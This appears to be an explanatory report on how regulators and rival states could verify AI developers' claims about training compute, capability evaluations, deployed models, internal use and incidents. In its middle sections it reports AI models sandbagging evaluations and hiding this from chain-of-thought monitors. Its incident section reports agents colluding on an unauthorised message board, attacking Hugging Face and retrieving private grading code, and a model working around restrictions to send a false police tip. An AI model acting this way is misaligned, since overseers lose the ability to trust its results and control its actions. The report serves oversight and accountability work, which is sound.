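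Rivals also have to worry about hidden flaws in the chips inside the monitoring equipment. Looking for one can mean stripping a chip layer by layer under a microscope, and a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system meant to work without new AI chips or any chip that both sides have to trust.

Under this plan, simple devices copy the traffic on a data centre's network cables and send the inspecting side only signed hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching data into a sealed room with no outside connections. Different computers there run the same analysis and compare results, so neither side has to rely on the other's machine. The room's only output is an answer in a format both sides agreed on in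 advance.

The draft aims for a system that takes weeks or months to install and adds less than 10 per cent, ideally less than 1 per cent, to the cost of the AI hardware. The system would use existing kinds of components, but guards or cameras would need to watch the equipment at all times.

Network taps between servers miss the data that chips inside a single server send each other. Tapping the links between those chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Even with good coverage, someone would still have to work out from the traffic whether the cluster had run only the declared jobs.

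False alarms could be more damaging than blind spots. A hash may fail to match because a state cheated, because of a software bug, or because a cosmic ray changed one bit in a computer's memory. Under the draft, the system would screen millions of jobs a day. Even at one million a day, an honest error rate of one in a million would produce about 365 false alarms a year. If a state could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, it could cheat with little fear of consequences. If its rival treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The draft therefore proposes trials to learn what ordinary errors look like, and a procedure, agreed beforehand, for revealing more information step by step until both sides know the cause.

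### A company under law and a rival state

A company is much easier to check than a state, because a company usually can't get its suppliers to lie for it. A regulator can compare a developer's figures with the cloud provider's bill, trust the chip maker's software, and order the developer to keep its checkpoints. But a rival government could tell its chip designers, cloud companies and developers to support the same false report.

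| Check | Company under law | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on declared figures | Worth doing for every report | Catches only careless lies |
| Hashes and replay | Practical for pretraining | Needs a site that both sides trust |
| Compute accounting | Good if an outside cloud provider supplies the hours | Finds only large diversions |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Seldom necessary | Promising, with inspectors on site |
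| Security features in chips | Probably good enough | Not yet safe to rely on |

For companies, a regulator could start now by requiring hashes of the training history during every large run. Hashes cost almost nothing, and without them a developer can't prove later that it didn't invent that history. The regulator could then replay a few runs a year. These checks could plausibly achieve the 17 per cent chance of detection needed to deter a lie worth $200 million when the penalty is $1 billion, but not the 99.5 per cent needed under SB 53.

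For rival states, access to the site can partly make up for immature technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods need years of research. Negotiators can also choose a rule that is easier to check, such as a limit on the number of chips a country may own, although this would restrict more harmless uses than a limit on training runs would.

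## Can false results from a capability evaluation be caught?

Checking a training run shows how a developer made a model but gives only a rough idea of what the model can do, so regulators also need capability evaluations. Results that overstate a model's abilities are much easier to catch than results that understate them. If a developer says that its model can break into a certain network, a tester can ask the model to do it. But no number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to break in, because a better attempt might succeed.

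In the first section's example, a developer reported that its model had failed to break into a test network in all 200 attempts. A model that succeeds 1.5 per cent of the time would still fail all 200 attempts in about one test out of 20. An attacker who ran that model 1,000 times would almost certainly break in. The result also applies only to the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave the model.

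An exaggerated ability is easier to disprove. Suppose a developer says that its model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an outsider sees ten successes in 20 attempts. If the claim were true, a result this poor would occur in only about one in 400 such tests.

### How developers inflate scores

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the test is contaminated, and a high score may come from memory. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new questions, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

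Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's rating. If the ratings of 27 equally good versions varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the average. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that private testing was open to all developers.

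Meta also used a specially tuned version. It announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1,417, which put it second on the site. According to a note, the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta denied training its models on test questions, but in January 2026 its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

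Outsiders noticed the difference within days because Meta had released the model and an independent site could test it. Meta paid no fine, but the episode embarrassed it in front of the developers it wanted as users. The inflated score had misled those same developers, much as false accounts mislead the people whose business a company wants.

Independent testers now run models themselves, keep some questions private and publish details of how they tested. They still face awkward choices, and in June 2026 they had to decide how to score refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Filters screened each prompt, and the system refused any that seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering, or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On graduate-level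 science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Both figures are correct, but a developer that published only the first without explanation would be crediting Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. A private test is much less useful once a developer has a copy.

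### When a test misses what a model can do

A developer can make a model look safe by testing it badly. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompts and access to tools. Most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Leaving out one such technique could therefore make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP look like one trained with 2 × 10²⁴.

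Safeguards can hide even more of a model's capabilities. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, so its scores revealed little about its abilities in those subjects.

Testers can reveal weak elicitation by reporting scores at several levels of effort. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts with one hour of computing, 9 per cent with ten hours and 30 per cent with a hundred. The success rate is still rising, so the developer can't honestly present any of these figures as the model's limit. If it reports only the first, an auditor who asks for the other two will see the problem without having to prove intent.

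The model itself may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues let models read a document saying that a high arithmetic score would lead their developer to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. A developer could therefore pass on a false result without knowing it. That would not be misreporting unless the developer had recklessly ignored signs of sandbagging.

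Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), in *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, told models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this from a second model that monitored their written reasoning. When the models did underperform, they escaped notice 16 to 36 per cent of the time, so the monitor caught roughly two thirds or more. That is well above the 17 per cent detection rate that would deter the $200 million lie in the earlier example. But newer models may hide their intentions better. A dishonest developer could also train its model to leave evidence of underperformance out of its reasoning, or refuse to show the reasoning to outsiders.

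*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder trial with a worse result. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models using the models' answers, their internal activity and further training, but could not do so reliably. Some of the underperforming models imitated a weaker model so well that their answers were not enough to identify them.

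However, further training did recover the hidden abilities, even when the testers could show the model only one correct solution. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. A regulator can still use the higher score to judge how dangerous a model is, but it would need stronger evidence to fine the developer for lying. For either purpose, testers need permission to train the model and at least one correct solution, which they may not have if the task is beyond human experts.

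### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Car makers have also sold cars that behaved differently when tested. American regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

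In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The study cost less than $100,000 and was for a non-profit group that had expected American diesels to be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within it.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen confessed to cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. By then it had been selling the cars for about seven years, and around 11 million worldwide had the cheating software. The scandal has cost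 the company more than €30 billion.

The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but it took another 16 months and a threat to future sales to establish that the company had cheated. An AI regulator that could only ask questions might have to wait even longer.

The nearest equivalent of a road test is to use a model through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer doesn't know who is testing it. This could expose a developer that had given official testers a weaker version. It works less well for dangerous abilities, because safeguards in the customer version can hide them, and not at all for a model that the developer uses only internally. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to recognise laboratory tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without any engineer intending it. Using an ordinary account doesn't prevent this if the questions look artificial.

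### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Outside testers can learn more if a developer lets them see its internal evidence. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A survey of staff who used the model had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error in its own favour.

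METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The review therefore caught a mistake and a weak argument, while independent testing answered the question the report was supposed to answer.

Anthropic's next report, in August, raised a subtler problem. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording is consistent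 with that number, but a reader without the private version could easily have taken it to mean 1.5 and couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It based this view on the private report and extensive other non-public data.

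METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

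Readers have to take much of this on trust. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, adds that METR was not allowed to assess how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could at least say that information was missing and whether its findings depended on it.

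Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an earlier review on weaker terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but if developers can veto reviews, the public can't tell how many unfavourable ones they have stopped.

After reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR staff wrote that they had to accept many of the company's claims in good faith, and that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Interviews and extra data make this harder, but most of the data still comes from the developer.

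### Can one number set a limit?

Judging all this evidence takes months, so a single number that developers could compare would be very useful. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

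Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

One advantage of perplexity is that it reflects better training methods, which a limit on FLOP does not account for. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold in California's SB 53. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world.

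The test text must not have been in the training data, so OpenAI uses its own private code. One of its staff called this code "a very good held out", meaning text kept back for testing, in a discussion quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*. Using OpenAI's figures for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. But OpenAI chose the text, ran the test and reported the result, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement without both the code and the models.

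Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's own models and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss also can't be compared directly between the two companies, because each measures it on its own data and in its own units. As Faisal explains, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the companies' loss curves.

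The first drawback is that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss on unseen text proves that a model predicts well, but a model with a high loss may still be capable.

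The second drawback is gaming. Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be extremely capable yet never write the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing one. Auditors would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out what the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst cases but say it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

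Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI's own figures support the point that loss fails to reflect much of a model's capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

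### What a shared test would fix

An independent body could hold one set of test texts for all developers. This would stop them from choosing texts that suit them and make the results comparable. The body would have to measure loss per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits them into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. The first looks better per token, but its total loss is 500 and the second's is 480, so the second is the better predictor.

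Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, ran such a test on 19 models with downloadable weights. The texts were all newer than the models' training data, and the type of text, such as code or web pages, made little difference. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that it is.

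A shared test would address contamination and make results comparable, but it would not stop a developer from deliberately worsening its model's results or training the model further after the test. For closed models, either the developer would have to hand over the model or the independent body would have to hand over the texts. The developer could first submit a hash of the finished model. The body could then release newly written texts, use them once and discard them, and the finished model could not have been trained on them.

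Someone would also have to enforce the limit. OpenAI's follow-up proposal of 30 November does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Kaplan would require three measurements besides loss: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would verify them. These measurements cover more of what matters than loss alone, but the speedup is hard to estimate precisely. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to make such an estimate, and the plausible range was a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, a developer near a limit of 2 could argue that it was above or below the limit.

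### Did the testers get the right model?

Even a perfect test doesn't measure the declared model if the developer gives the testers a different one. A tester who has the weights can compute their hash and compare it with the declared hash. This comparison takes minutes, uses a decades-old method, and would have exposed the difference between Meta's two versions of Maverick before anyone voted. But the hash also changes if the developer compresses the weights to run the model more cheaply, so the developer has to declare each version separately.

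Most testers never get the model's weights. They send prompts to the developer's computers and receive answers. For Fable 5, Anthropic's coding software logged each switch to a weaker model, but a dishonest developer could switch models without logging it.

Attestation could help testers detect whether a developer has substituted a different model. A secure chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a record of the software it has loaded, which can include a hash of the weights. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Companies already sell chips with this technology, including Nvidia's H100 and later chips. But the developer has the machines, and in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Attestation is probably good enough to catch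 a casual substitution, but not one by a state.

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trusting a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights. FlashProve is only a prototype, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally.

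Proving the answer to every customer's request would be far too expensive, but a test is much smaller. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a proving speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 25 hours and cost roughly $50 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Tests in which a model works for days would cost much more. If a developer had trained the declared model to underperform, the proof would confirm only that the bad answers came from that model.

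## Can false claims about a deployed AI system be caught?

Even if official testers examine the right model, customers may get a different one. A developer may also be honest about what it sells but mislead a regulator about what it runs in-house. The chance of catching a false claim about deployment depends mainly on who can see the facts:

| Subject | Invented example | Who can see the facts? |
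|---|---|---|
| Service to customers | "Customers get the full version of the model" | Any customer can test it |
| Safeguards | "The model won't help with cyberattacks, and we watch for misuse" | Customers can test refusals, but only the company sees its monitoring |
| Internal use | "Only 300 of our engineers use the model" | The company |
| Incidents | "No agent has left its test environment" | The company, and sometimes a victim |

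### Is the advertised model behind the service?

A company that sells access to a model can save money by compressing the weights or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Cryptographic proofs could rule this out but still require too much computation for everyday use. Outsiders can instead test the answers statistically.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test for models whose weights the tester can download. The tester puts the same questions to a trusted copy and to the service, about ten times each, and counts how many characters match, position by position. Let a be the average number of matches between two answers from the copy, b the average between two answers from the service, and c the average between one answer from each. The test then calculates

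a + b − 2c,

a form of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy. If the copy and the service run the same model, the three averages should be nearly equal and the result close to zero. With averages of 60, 64 and 55, it would be 60 + 64 − 110 = 14.

To find out whether a result of 14 could easily arise by chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation. If 12 out of 1,000 shuffles give 14 or more, the p-value is 1.2 per cent. A tester who flags every service with a p-value below 5 per cent will wrongly flag about one in 20 honest services.

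In experiments with compressed, retrained and otherwise altered models, the test had a median detection rate of 77 per cent. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. If all 31 had been running Meta's weights unchanged, the test would have flagged only one or two by chance.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later applied the test to compressed versions of smaller models, with less encouraging results. The detection rate was always below 20 per cent and usually close to 5 per cent. The test also flags 5 per cent of honest services, so at that detection rate a flag doesn't help distinguish a compressed model from an honest service. Copies of the same model also gave very different answers when providers ran them with different software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

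A provider is harder to catch if it cheats only some of the time. The expected test result depends on the square of the share of requests sent to a cheaper model, so diverting a tenth of requests shrinks it to a hundredth of what it would be if all were diverted. The tester would then need roughly a hundred times as many answers, but the provider would save only a tenth as much money.

A tester that asks the same question ten times is also easy to detect. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, which needs only one answer per question from the service. The tester generates about 100 answers from its own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how well each fits the copy's predictions. If the two models are the same, about a tenth of the service's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If the provider shares its random seed,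 the tester can run a stricter check by working out which words the model should have chosen.

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and outsiders don't have one for OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models. A regulator could partly get around this by having official testers save several thousand of a model's answers before its release. Later, the testers could buy access through an ordinary account and compare the new answers with the saved ones. The developer would have to declare every update, filter and hidden instruction added in the meantime, since any of these can change the answers.

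Safeguards that refuse requests are easier to test. Suppose a developer says that a certain attack gets past its filters once in 1,000 attempts. If an outsider succeeds five times in 1,000, the claim is probably false, because if it were true, fewer than one such test in 250 would produce that many successes. But customers can't see whether anyone reads the alerts their attempts set off, or which other customers have a version with fewer safeguards.

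### What California learns about internal use

Customers cannot access a model that a developer uses only internally, so California relies on the quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to send to its Office of Emergency Services. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

SB 53 lets the developer choose the assessment method and doesn't say how detailed the summary must be. The office, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, gets no power under the law to test the model or search the developer's computers. Because the summaries are confidential, researchers and journalists can't compare them with what the developer's staff tell them.

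Suppose a summary says that 300 engineers use a model and that a person approves every connection to the internet, when in fact 3,000 engineers use it and another AI model approves the connections. A power meter wouldn't reveal the difference, and neither would a hash of the weights, because the model is the one the developer declared. An employee could expose the lie, with some legal protection, but only if they knew what the company had told the state.

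Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders examine how they use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

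That assessment covered only one month, and outside testers often have less to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers often get limited model access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

### Evaluators inside the company

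Outsiders who stay inside a company can notice when its practices change. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every leading developer host a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable, and pointed to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

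American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks full-time. A bank must give them access to its records and can't make them leave, and lying to them can be a crime. Examiners can still miss a great deal. In early 2012 about 110 of them worked at JPMorgan Chase, but none were stationed in the investment office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion that year. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left data on those trades out of its routine reports to regulators.

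Under the terms Anthropic set out in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company computers, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their findings.

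A developer's right to redact an outside assessment can remove a lot of the evidence. For the assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes what sounds like a narrower right, to redact "certain sensitive findings". METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. The redactions did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold.

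OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four AI safety and research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocol also covers disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review only the tests OpenAI uses after training to look for behaviour such as deception. METR had also reviewed how OpenAI monitors its own agents, and reported in October that the system had needed improvement.

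Many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the pilot does not meet that pledge, but calls the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, whose terms are less demanding.

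| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What examiners demand, by law | Close to that of the company's risk team | An agreed scope |
| Publication | Findings mostly stay secret | METR publishes | Each assessor publishes |
| Company's control over publication | Little to control | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |
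| Who can end it? | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI, or it ends on schedule |

METR therefore has access comparable to a bank examiner's, at least at Anthropic, but not the same authority. An examiner who finds a false report can start a process that ends in a fine, while METR can publish its disagreement and hope that customers, investors or a regulator will act on it.

### What could an embedded evaluator miss?

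Six evaluators can't follow everything at a company with thousands of staff. Suppose the company uses its models internally in 400 ways and has misdescribed one of them to the state. If the evaluators examine a random 20 each quarter and always recognise a false description, they have a 5 per cent chance of catching it in a quarter and a 19 per cent chance in a year. That is just above the 17 per cent needed to deter the $200 million lie in the earlier example. A six-week visit at the same pace would have only a 2 or 3 per cent chance. If the company can keep the misdescribed use outside the agreed scope, the evaluators have no chance of catching the false description, however long they stay.

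In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A company that wants to mislead its reviewers can prepare the answers and coach the employees. Documents that staff wrote for each other months earlier are harder to fake, provided the reviewers can search for them directly instead of relying on the company's selection.

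In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are currently too general and imprecise to prove or disprove. Even an evaluator with full access couldn't disprove "we monitor our agents carefully", but one log entry could disprove "a person approves every connection to the internet". Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and see which evaluators were too friendly.

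Evaluators' friendliness with developers is a concern. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

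The point about authority is the strongest of these, since METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of its independence. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose its access, and no law would require Anthropic to restore it. An evaluator that knows this may soften its criticism to keep its access.

Ending the arrangement would at least attract attention, much as North Korea's refusal of inspectors did. Customers and regulators would ask what the company wanted to hide. If a pilot has a fixed end date, a company that dislikes the findings can let it expire without attracting that attention. In November Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into federal legislation, which would take the decision away from companies.

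### Who revealed the incidents of 2026?

Incidents sometimes leave evidence outside the company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Hugging Face could examine its own computers, so OpenAI couldn't count on keeping the attack secret. But a victim's records show only what the attackers did on its machines. Investigators needed OpenAI's logs to learn how the agents had organised themselves and what they were trying to do.

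OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

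Cotra, one of the three investigators, notes that the team published its methods but not its prompts or code. Outsiders can therefore assess the argument but can't repeat the analysis.

In another part of the episode, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Hugging Face could not have seen this and there was no outside victim, so the public knows about it only because OpenAI reported it. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI left out similar events.

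In its main disclosure, on 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police were an outside witness because they had received the tip, but it went to spam, and they apparently learned what it was only from Anthropic. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

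| Event | Outside victim or witness | Main source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI's logs, which outside investigators examined |
| Commands on OpenAI's research computers | None | OpenAI |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | The police, who had it in spam | Anthropic |

These cases suggest that an incident is hard to deny when it has a victim, but that most of the details still come from the developer. Anthropic's report also shows that a company may disclose incidents that nobody outside it had recognised. It doesn't show how often companies keep quiet about such incidents, because any that a company hides are missing from the comparison.

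Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company deliberately delayed a report. If it reports an incident two months late, it may have taken that long to notice one bad action among millions of log entries, or it may have noticed at once and said nothing. Only internal records would show which happened. An embedded evaluator could check when staff first discussed the incident, provided the agreed scope included such messages.

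Reports from outside witnesses can also help estimate how many incidents a company has left out. Suppose outsiders independently notice ten incidents, and six of them are among the 30 on the company's list. If the company is as likely to list those ten as any others, its list covers about 60 per cent of all incidents, and the true total is about 50. A dishonest company would list every incident it knew outsiders had seen, to make its list look complete. The regulator should therefore collect victims' reports in confidence and ask for the company's list before revealing any of those reports. California's emergency office already has to accept incident reports from the public and from developers, so it could try this without a new law.

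## Which false reports are beyond detection?

Outside witnesses can reveal some of the incidents a company hides, but many false reports about AI have none. The chance of catching these reports depends largely on how much physical evidence the hidden activity produces. A big data centre, which needs land, power and cooling, is easier to detect than a better training method, which may be a few pages of code.

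The table below ranks false reports by how much physical evidence they leave, from most to least. "Hopeless" means that only an insider or a lucky accident would reveal the lie.

| What the report hides | Physical evidence | Detection: company under law | Detection: rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site with 100,000 H100s | Huge power supply and cooling | Likely | Likely |
| A site with 10,000 H100s | Power and cooling of a factory | Likely | Uncertain |
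| Training spread over many small sites | Chip purchases and technicians' visits | Likely | Uncertain |
| A site with 1,000 H100s or fewer | Cooling like a hotel's | Uncertain | Hopeless |
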